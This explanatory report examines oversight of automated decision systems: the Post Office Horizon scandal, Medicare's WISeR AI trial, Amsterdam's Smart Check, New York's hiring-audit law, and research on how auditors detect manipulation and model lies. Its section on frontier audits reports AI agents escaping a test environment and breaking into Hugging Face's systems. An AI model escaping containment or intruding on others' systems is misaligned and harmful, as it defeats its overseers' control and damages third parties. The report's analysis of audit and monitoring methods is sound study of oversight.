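Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of British post office branches from 1999. If it recorded more money than a branch held, the subpostmaster who ran the branch had to make up the difference. The Post Office could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in the same case. Defects in the software made money appear to be missing when it was not.

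Someone looking at total convictions could have seen a sharp rise. Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on the strength of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015, against 90 in the previous 11 years. That is over 50 a year compared with about eight. Most of the 90 came after the Post Office first used Horizon in 1996, so the rate before Horizon was even lower. The software might have been exposing thefts that used to go undetected, or it might have been showing losses that never happened. A jury with one set of branch accounts could hardly tell which. Comparing many branches before and after they received the software would at least have raised the question.

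Subpostmasters asked for such a review for years. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported seven of their cases in May 2009, and they formed an action group that September. Members of Parliament took up the complaints, and in 2012 the Post Office agreed to hire Second Sight, a firm of forensic investigators. In its interim report in 2013, Second Sight described software defects that had affected some branches but said it had so far found no fault across the whole system. The Post Office emphasised the second finding. That year a barrister also advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. People those courts had convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

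In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and closed the mediation scheme for subpostmasters' complaints. Its chief lawyer sent Computer Weekly a threatening letter at about the same time, according to the publication's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. When 555 claimants sued, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them. It tried to have the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, removed from the case after he ruled against it. He refused to step down, and Sir Peter Coulson, an appeal judge, rejected the Post Office's request to challenge that decision, as Rose (2026) recounts in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*.

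The lawsuit forced the Post Office to disclose technical records, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Post Office had resisted giving the claimants this log, which was among the most useful evidence in the trial. In December 2019 the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the software was reliable to a belief that the earth is flat. The claimants had already settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to their lawyers and funders. Few individuals could have paid for such a review, and no single subpostmaster's claim would have justified the cost.

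A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams began in September 2020 without legal powers. The government made it statutory in June 2021 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The inquiry could then compel witnesses and documents. By July 2025 it had heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. But the Post Office's former chief lawyer declined to give oral evidence. She lives in Australia and is not a British national, and Williams had no adequate means of making her attend. Her regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over allegations that she failed to co-operate fully with the inquiry.

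The inquiry's first volume covers the human consequences and compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that some people had to repay small sums, others went to prison, and some died before they received any money. Williams also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. This is closer to concealment than to innocent confidence, although "should have known" could also describe people who never asked. A later volume is due to explain who knew what. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and described even that as unlikely, and the volume does not appear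 to have come out since.

Parliament quashed the convictions by a special Act in May 2024. By the end of September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made it easier for the Post Office to avoid review. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could rely on its records. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which wanted courts to presume that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence otherwise, as Computer Weekly explains.

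The presumption is practical, because courts rely on phone records, bank statements and breath-test machines every day, and few trials would gain from an engineer's evidence that the machine was working. A defendant can rebut it, but only with evidence of a fault, and in the Horizon cases the Post Office and its supplier held that evidence. A subpostmaster who asked for the error records could be told that she had given no reason to think there were errors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without the data she wanted, and she went to prison while pregnant.

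When an organisation prosecutes on the basis of its own software, the presumption that the software is reliable gives it a reason not to investigate, on top of the fear of liability. If it audits the software and finds bugs, it has to disclose them to the defence and may lose its cases, but it can keep relying on the presumption if it never looks.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the rule. Its paper, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), described the rule as a presumption "that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary". The justice minister Sarah Sackman said at the time that unquestioning acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. In September 2026 the government's web page still listed the consultation as closed with no outcome, and the presumption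 appears to remain in force.

A modest reform would keep the presumption for routine devices but remove it where the case depends on software that the prosecutor or its contractor controls. The prosecutor would then have to produce a recent system review or at least the error log. Doing so would have cost the Post Office something in every prosecution, but much less than the £100 million it later spent on litigation.

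### WISeR

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans who are 65 or older or have a disability. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation, which is approval before a doctor treats a patient. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial, which introduces prior authorisation in six states for six years. In each state, a private company uses AI to check requests for 13 services against Medicare's rules. The services include injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

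CMS had a serious reason to try WISeR. Average Medicare spending on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes made up 83% of all spending on the services WISeR covers, and the health department's inspector general had warned of fraud.

CMS says that licensed clinicians, not the software, decide every recommendation not to pay, and that WISeR excludes emergency care and services where delay would put patients at substantial risk. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, the agency can withhold payment from a company that performs badly, order it to correct its faults or remove it from the programme. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, told reporters that the programme aims "to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care",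 according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

#### How outsiders asked for the records

On 29 January 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked CMS for records of its contracts with the companies, how it pays them, any audits, and any tests of the software for accuracy or bias. The law gave the agency 20 working days to reply in substance. CMS acknowledged the request on 14 February. On 24 March its website listed the expected response date as "Undetermined", and EFF sued the next day, as set out in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026).

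EFF's lawyer told Courthouse News that CMS gave no reason for the delay. American agencies often miss this deadline because they have too many requests and too few staff, so eight weeks of silence is weak evidence that CMS wanted to hide something. CMS's response to Congress is more suggestive. According to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, lawmakers asked more than once for the contracts and the companies' applications, and CMS declined to make them public. A House committee later voted down an attempt to obtain more documents.

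Congress had also missed a chance to examine WISeR before it began, because CMS introduced it by a notice and did not submit it to Congress as a new rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO reasoned that the notice affected the rights and obligations of doctors and patients. The health department had argued that the model was voluntary and changed nobody's rights, as Medical Economics (2026) reports. Because this was a real legal disagreement, GAO's decision does not show that CMS was trying to avoid scrutiny. Senate Democrats then tried to end the programme but lost a party-line vote.

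The lawsuit did produce documents, and EFF published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more on 27 October. The documents include the companies' contracts, weekly progress reports and letters from CMS to the companies.

#### What is in the records, and what EFF argues from them

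A month before launch, Innovaccer, the WISeR company for Ohio, told CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. CMS kept the launch date. Innovaccer then said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because this was "the only path available". CMS says WISeR companies should answer within 72 hours, but one progress report listed a request that had waited 83 days. Two companies turned down over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington state, rejected more than it approved. EFF reports these facts and gives page numbers for them.

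The records also cast doubt on how well CMS's payment rules restrain the companies. For each request it denies, a company earns a share of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to EFF's complaint, though HEALTH CARE un-covered gives 25%. It earns nothing if a patient overturns the denial on appeal. A low quality score cuts its pay by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $200 per denial and makes 1,000 justified denials, for $200,000. If it adds 200 wrong ones that nobody appeals, it still earns $216,000 after a 10% pay cut. CMS could also expel the company, which would cost it far more. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the agency's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", but this does not prove that any company acted on that incentive.

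EFF goes further, arguing that the AI appears to deny care at disproportionately high rates. Its complaint relies on figures from Texas, where the companies' process approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. It compares these with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. But CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so one would expect a lower approval rate even if every decision were correct.

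Together, the two Texas figures imply that out of 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first and reviewers then approved 22 of these. CMS could say that its human safeguard caught the software's mistakes. A critic could answer that more than half of the people whose requests were held up were entitled to the treatment they had to wait for. Both may be right, but neither claim establishes whether the remaining 16 refusals were correct.

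In a survey about Innovaccer, several doctors described patients in pain who were waiting for an answer, and one complained of cases that had waited over a month and a half. The responses are enough to show that these waits happened, but not how common they were, because people with a grievance are more likely to fill in such a form. They came from Ohio, where the company had promised to approve everything, so they are also a reason not to blame every harm on the AI's judgement. An unfinished portal can also delay an injection.

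Use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states, according to an early study of the programme, published as a research letter in the medical journal JAMA and described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The researchers could not tell whether patients had given up useless treatment or treatment they needed. To find out, clinicians would have to reread a random sample of the refused requests without knowing what the software had recommended.

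CMS has been more willing to supervise its contractors than to allow outside scrutiny. According to EFF's inventory of the documents, the agency demanded information or a plan for correcting faults from four of the six companies. It ordered Virtix to improve after the company missed its deadlines. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that in April the agency postponed two of the services, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time for preparation. This is much better than Robodebt, whose managers kept sending notices while the evidence against them mounted. However, EFF's inventory lists no results from tests of the AI for accuracy or bias, which were among the first things the group had asked for. Either CMS has yet to release them or there are none.

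### Why Amsterdam could open Smart Check

Amsterdam acted very differently with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city consulted outside experts while building the model and put the plan to a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who opposed it. It later gave the journalists unusually full access to the model and its results.

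The model used 15 facts about an applicant and left out nationality and gender. In early tests it still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reduced the difference by reweighting past cases in the training data, then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

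Amsterdam's officials were in a much easier position than the Post Office's, though they may also have been more honest. They tested Smart Check before they depended on it, so a bad result did not lead to repayments or overturned convictions. Caseworkers were already checking applications and could carry on. The city had built the model for itself and chosen a type that people could inspect, so it did not need a vendor's permission to show it to anyone. It had also presented the project as an attempt to find out whether a fair model was possible. The politician in charge therefore resembled Campbell's experimental administrator, who can admit that something failed because he never promised it would work.

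The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also helped. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. After that, keeping a fraud model secret was a large political risk for a Dutch city. Amsterdam had all of these conditions at once, so it is difficult to say how much each one mattered. The timing of the test was probably the most important, and it is the easiest for other organisations to copy.

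### How organisations resisted, and how often

| Form of resistance | Example | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the reviewer | A Social Services official misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt | Bodies that could compel evidence |
| Seeking a favourable opinion | Social Services asked for advice to justify averaging | Test cases in the Federal Court |
| Correcting single cases and keeping the rule | Human Services accepted its tribunal defeats and went on averaging | Test cases in the Federal Court |
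| Dismissing the reviewer | The Post Office ended Second Sight's work | A lawsuit by 555 claimants |
| Making review expensive | The Post Office spent over £100 million on litigation | Outside funding for the claimants |
| Holding back error records | Subpostmasters could not get Horizon data for their trials | Disclosure in the claimants' lawsuit |
| Answering late, for whatever reason | CMS missed the deadline for EFF's request | EFF's lawsuit, in part |

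Nobody can tell from such cases how common resistance is, because they include only organisations whose resistance came to light. If ten organisations in one country hide a faulty system, a thousand do so in another, and journalists or courts expose ten in each, both countries will have ten scandals and ten inquiry reports. Organisations that let an auditor in and fix the faults he finds rarely attract an inquiry, so they are mostly missing from the record too.

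The known cases also had unusual features that helped to expose them. Victims of Robodebt and Horizon received letters demanding a specific sum, and thousands of people could compare their letters. A job applicant whom a program has ranked too low receives the same rejection as every other unsuccessful applicant, and has no reason to suspect an error.

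## What happens when the law demands disclosure or an audit?

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It is meant to help job applicants who cannot tell whether a program treated them fairly. An employer that uses such software to choose whom to hire or promote must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. Very few employers have published an audit, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

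### What Local Law 144 requires

The auditor has to compare how the software treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the software picks who goes through to the next stage, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it picks, then divides that by the highest share for any group to get the group's impact ratio. For example, if the software picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

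American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking it. Applicants could still use the figure against the employer in a federal lawsuit. Illinois, by contrast, prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice, under amendments to its Human Rights Act in force since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

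### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Local Law 144 applies only to software that replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same program can therefore have different duties. An employer that gives the program's score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each needs an audit, while one that gives the score 30% and the interview 40% doesn't.

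These weights describe the employer's policy, which may differ from what its recruiters do. A recruiter with 500 applications may open only the 20 with the highest scores, whatever the policy on interviews. The score then determines the outcome for the other 480 people. The case for an audit grows stronger the more recruiters over-rely on a score, but the employer decides whether one is needed and may not know how its recruiters work. The law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

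In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study, *Null Compliance*, found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13. Eleven employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit, also about 5%.

These figures do not show how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it uses no hiring software, has never heard of the law, has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its software is not covered, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it prefers to hide, or one on a page that the students missed. Employers can also send the notice by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for any jobs. The researchers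 call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders see no evidence that an employer complied but lack the information to conclude that it did not.

The researchers also contacted the employers. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. That may have helped applicants, but it is impossible to be sure, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

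### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 in response to complaints, and the law gives it no power to investigate employers on its own initiative. If an employer fails to notify an applicant that a program will assess her, she therefore has to suspect it herself before she can complain. When *Null Compliance* was published, its researchers knew of no complaints.

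People who did complain might not have reached the department. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the main figures. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

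The 17 potential problems do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company may account for several of them and some may turn out to be harmless. But both teams read the same published audits, and the gap between one and 17 is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Reading the audits more closely would be an inexpensive improvement, but it would not address employers who publish no audit. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate.

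### Audits that comply and reveal little

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list and employers post their audits in many different places. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though an employer that has stopped using its software does not need one.

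The law allows auditors to use invented test data when an employer has too little real data. About 16% of the reports used such data, and some auditors gave fake applicants random scores. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit will usually make the software look fair even if it is biased against some real applicants. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

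Even an audit of real applicants can measure the wrong thing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio based on those scores is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, which gives the women an impact ratio of one third. The published ratio of 1 is correct, but it does not help a woman estimate her chance of an interview.

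Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratio by assuming that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to one group, and that the software had picked either none or all of them. Suppose the software picks 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants left the question about sex blank. If they were all women and the software picked none of them, the selection rate for women falls to 45/150, or 30%, and the impact ratio to 0.6. If it picked all of them, the rate rises to 95/150, or 63%, and the impact ratio to 1.27.

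On this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. An impact ratio of 0.9 is therefore weak reassurance if the auditor does not know which groups a large share of the applicants belong to, though neither percentage is an estimate of how much discrimination there is.

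The reported results look better in one study than in the other. *Null Compliance* found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. The figures differ partly because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, and an audit can contain dozens of ratios but needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. The second study also covered many more audits. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, people who work for audit firms said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. If they are right, employers with good results are probably more willing to publish them, which fits the reports of clients who paid for an audit and then did not release it.

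Some auditors also drew stronger conclusions than their data allowed. One declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been too lenient with paying clients, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the results.

### Disclosure by public agencies

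Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982 requires federal agencies to publish information about how they make decisions that affect the public, even if nobody requests it. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees the Act, searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without saying whether they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions. The report came out on 21 January 2026, according to Sparke Helmore's *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

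As in New York, a lack of disclosure is weak evidence of hidden automation, because an agency with authority to automate decisions may not be using it. OAIC found outside evidence of automation at only a few of the agencies that had not disclosed it. It chose not to ask the rest, because it wanted to know what an ordinary person could find with a simple search. That is a fair test of openness, but it doesn't show how many agencies automate decisions. OAIC's guidelines had also never said that agencies must disclose automation, so some may not have realised that they had to. OAIC is now changing the guidelines, and IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that OAIC made consultation on them a priority for 2026.

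One agency in the review had published a statement that it does not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but its online portal calculates fees automatically. The statement can still be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. Robodebt did not need AI either, so a duty to disclose only AI might not have covered it. OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every kind of automation, including simple calculators. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, was one of the four agencies that disclosed their automation, and it has a web page explaining the kinds it uses.

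The Australian Act also gives agencies a reason to publish their rules. If someone could lawfully have avoided the effect of an unpublished rule by knowing about it, the agency must not disadvantage them by applying it. This protection is useful, but people can rely on it only once they learn that the rule exists.

Spain's Supreme Court has required the government to disclose a system's source code, not just its existence. The system, BOSCO, checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for transparency, believed that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts sided with it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and granted Civio access.

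Source code is especially useful in a case like BOSCO because the software applies fixed legal criteria, and a programmer can compare each step with the regulation. The code of a machine-learned system would reveal much less without the data and error rates. Civio also had to wait seven years, and any household that BOSCO wrongly refused in the meantime went without its discount unless it successfully challenged the refusal.

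### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing asylum claims. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep technical documentation and build in ways for people to oversee it. National authorities can demand the documentation, and under stricter conditions the source code, without waiting for a complaint.

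A vendor can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. But the vendor must record its reasons, and it cannot use this exemption if the system profiles people, as most software that ranks job applicants does. This is much tighter than the New York rule. The Act is weaker on audits, because for most of the listed uses the vendor can check its own compliance without an outside auditor.

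Nobody knows yet how well this will work. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028.

### What an auditor needs

Arguments between auditors and companies tend to be about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access matters compared with the number of questions an auditor can ask the model and the computing power available to analyse the answers. They trained small neural networks as auditors, gave them different amounts of each resource and measured how well they did.

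One task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models to test this. When the auditor had a reasonably large network, asking more questions reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor with enough of the model's answers can calculate the gap from them. As with the Houston teachers' scores, a vendor's trade secrets need not prevent such a test. The auditor would still need to know which group each person belongs to, and DWP's fairness assessment and many of the New York audits lacked enough of that information.

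Access matters far more when the auditor does not trust the company. In another task, the developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different case. An auditor with only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess which ones were false, no matter how many it had. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the average score to about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

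Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies told by four large language models. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, the auditor scored 0.92 on the same scale, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But its best average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the models told kinds of lies that were absent from its training data. Real auditors can't choose which lies they will meet, so the lower score is probably the better guide. The models in the first two tasks were tiny and artificial, and the exact amounts may not apply to a hospital or a bank.

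Auditors also need legal protection, because a researcher who tests a company's system without permission may be breaking its terms of service and risks a lawsuit or a blocked account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. Preventing employers' published audits from being used as evidence in court, as some American states did with environmental self-audits, would probably lead employers to publish more of them, but would take evidence away from applicants who had suffered discrimination.

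### How a company can cheat an auditor

A company that knows which questions come from an auditor can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching it for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. The regulators then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

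Cheating on a fairness audit can take very little effort. Suppose an auditor sends a company 400 test cases, half men and half women, and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between their acceptance rates. The real gap is 6 points in favour of men. Changing one man's acceptance to a rejection lowers the men's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the company can pass by changing two answers. In general, it has to change at least

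(real gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

answers, which here is 0.01 × 200 = 2.

The auditor can check for altered answers by including a few cases for which it already knows the system's real answer, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company changes 2 of 400 answers, and the auditor includes five such cases that the company cannot recognise, the chance that at least one of them has a changed answer is 1 − (1 − 2/400)⁵, or about 2.5%.

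Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of cases. The company first has to answer, say, 2,000 cases and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Since the company does not know which 400 the auditor retrieves, it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, that takes ten changes instead of two.

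Ten out of 2,000 is the same proportion as two out of 400, so the trap would catch the company no more often than before. The method still helps because the auditor's sample is random. If the gap across all 2,000 cases is exactly 5 points, the gap among the auditor's 400 will exceed 5 points about half the time, and the company will then fail. To be reasonably sure of passing, the company has to change many more answers, which makes the trap more likely to catch it. The sample also has to be large enough that a fair company is unlikely to fail by chance.

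The researchers calculated the chance of catching a cheating company for models trained on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data. Their method often roughly doubled that chance, but it stayed very small for the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases. They assumed the company wanted an 80% chance of passing. A company willing to accept a lower chance would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

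### Outside audits of AI developers

Developers of the most advanced AI models have so far faced few binding audits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices looking into seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on advanced AI did not oblige OpenAI to report the incident, because its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow. Scope was also a problem in New York.

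*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues that auditors should have deep and secure access to developers' non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that can withstand deception. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same (ANI news agency, September 2026). Embedded evaluators can see far more than outsiders can, but a company that invites them can choose people it is comfortable with and end a voluntary arrangement when it likes.

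Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would create a federal requirement. A legal duty is harder to drop than a pledge, but experience with Local Law 144 suggests that it doesn't guarantee effective review. How much the audits reveal will depend largely on whether developers can pick their auditors and limit the questions, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face investigation.

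### Which legal features seem to matter

| Law | Who decides whether it applies | Who checks the system | Can a public body look into it without a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | An auditor hired by the employer | It can read published audits, but has no power to investigate |
| Australia's Freedom of Information Act | The agency, with guidance from OAIC | Nobody, as the agency only has to publish information | Yes, OAIC can review what agencies publish |
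| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act lists the uses, and vendors can claim limited exemptions | The vendor, for most listed uses | Yes |

The question of scope probably matters most, because an employer that decides it is not covered never reaches the other two questions. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any software that gives job applicants a score or rank, however the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some employers who barely look at the score, but the burden on them seems acceptable because they could avoid the audit by switching the score off.

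The best evidence on choosing auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of assigning the auditor. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than discrimination. Still, a city could copy the whole package by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

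Letting inspectors act without a complaint would help most where victims don't know that a system exists. It need not be expensive. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement each year listing the software it uses to score or rank applicants, or declaring that it uses none. An employer that filed nothing would be breaking the law, and inspectors could check a random sample of those that did file.

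## How can appropriate reliance be told from over-reliance?

The New York audits test a hiring program's scores, but not what recruiters do with them. A recruiter who rejects every applicant with a low score may trust the program too much, or may have read the applications and come to the same conclusion. The employer's records look the same either way. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the recruiter would have decided without the score.

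### Deciding before and after the advice

Experimenters can tell appropriate reliance from over-reliance by asking people to decide twice. A participant studies a case and gives an answer, sees the system's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists developed this method to study how people use advice from other people. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use it to define four outcomes for cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

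| First answer | System's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the system | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the system | Incorrect reliance on the system, or over-reliance |

Cases in which a person's first answer matches the advice do not count. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when someone agrees with the advice, her answers cannot show whether she relied on it or on her own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical reason for recording the first answer, because it matters whether the system's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or she would have been wrong anyway.

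Two ratios summarise the four outcomes:

switching ratio = correct switches ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the system right

holding ratio = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was right and the system wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call the switching ratio relative AI reliance and the holding ratio relative self-reliance. A person with a low switching ratio often rejects good advice, and one with a low holding ratio often gives in to bad advice.

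### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose a caseworker handles 1,000 claims with software that recommends paying or refusing each one. She decides each claim on her own, sees the recommendation, and then decides again. Somebody later establishes the right answer for every claim.

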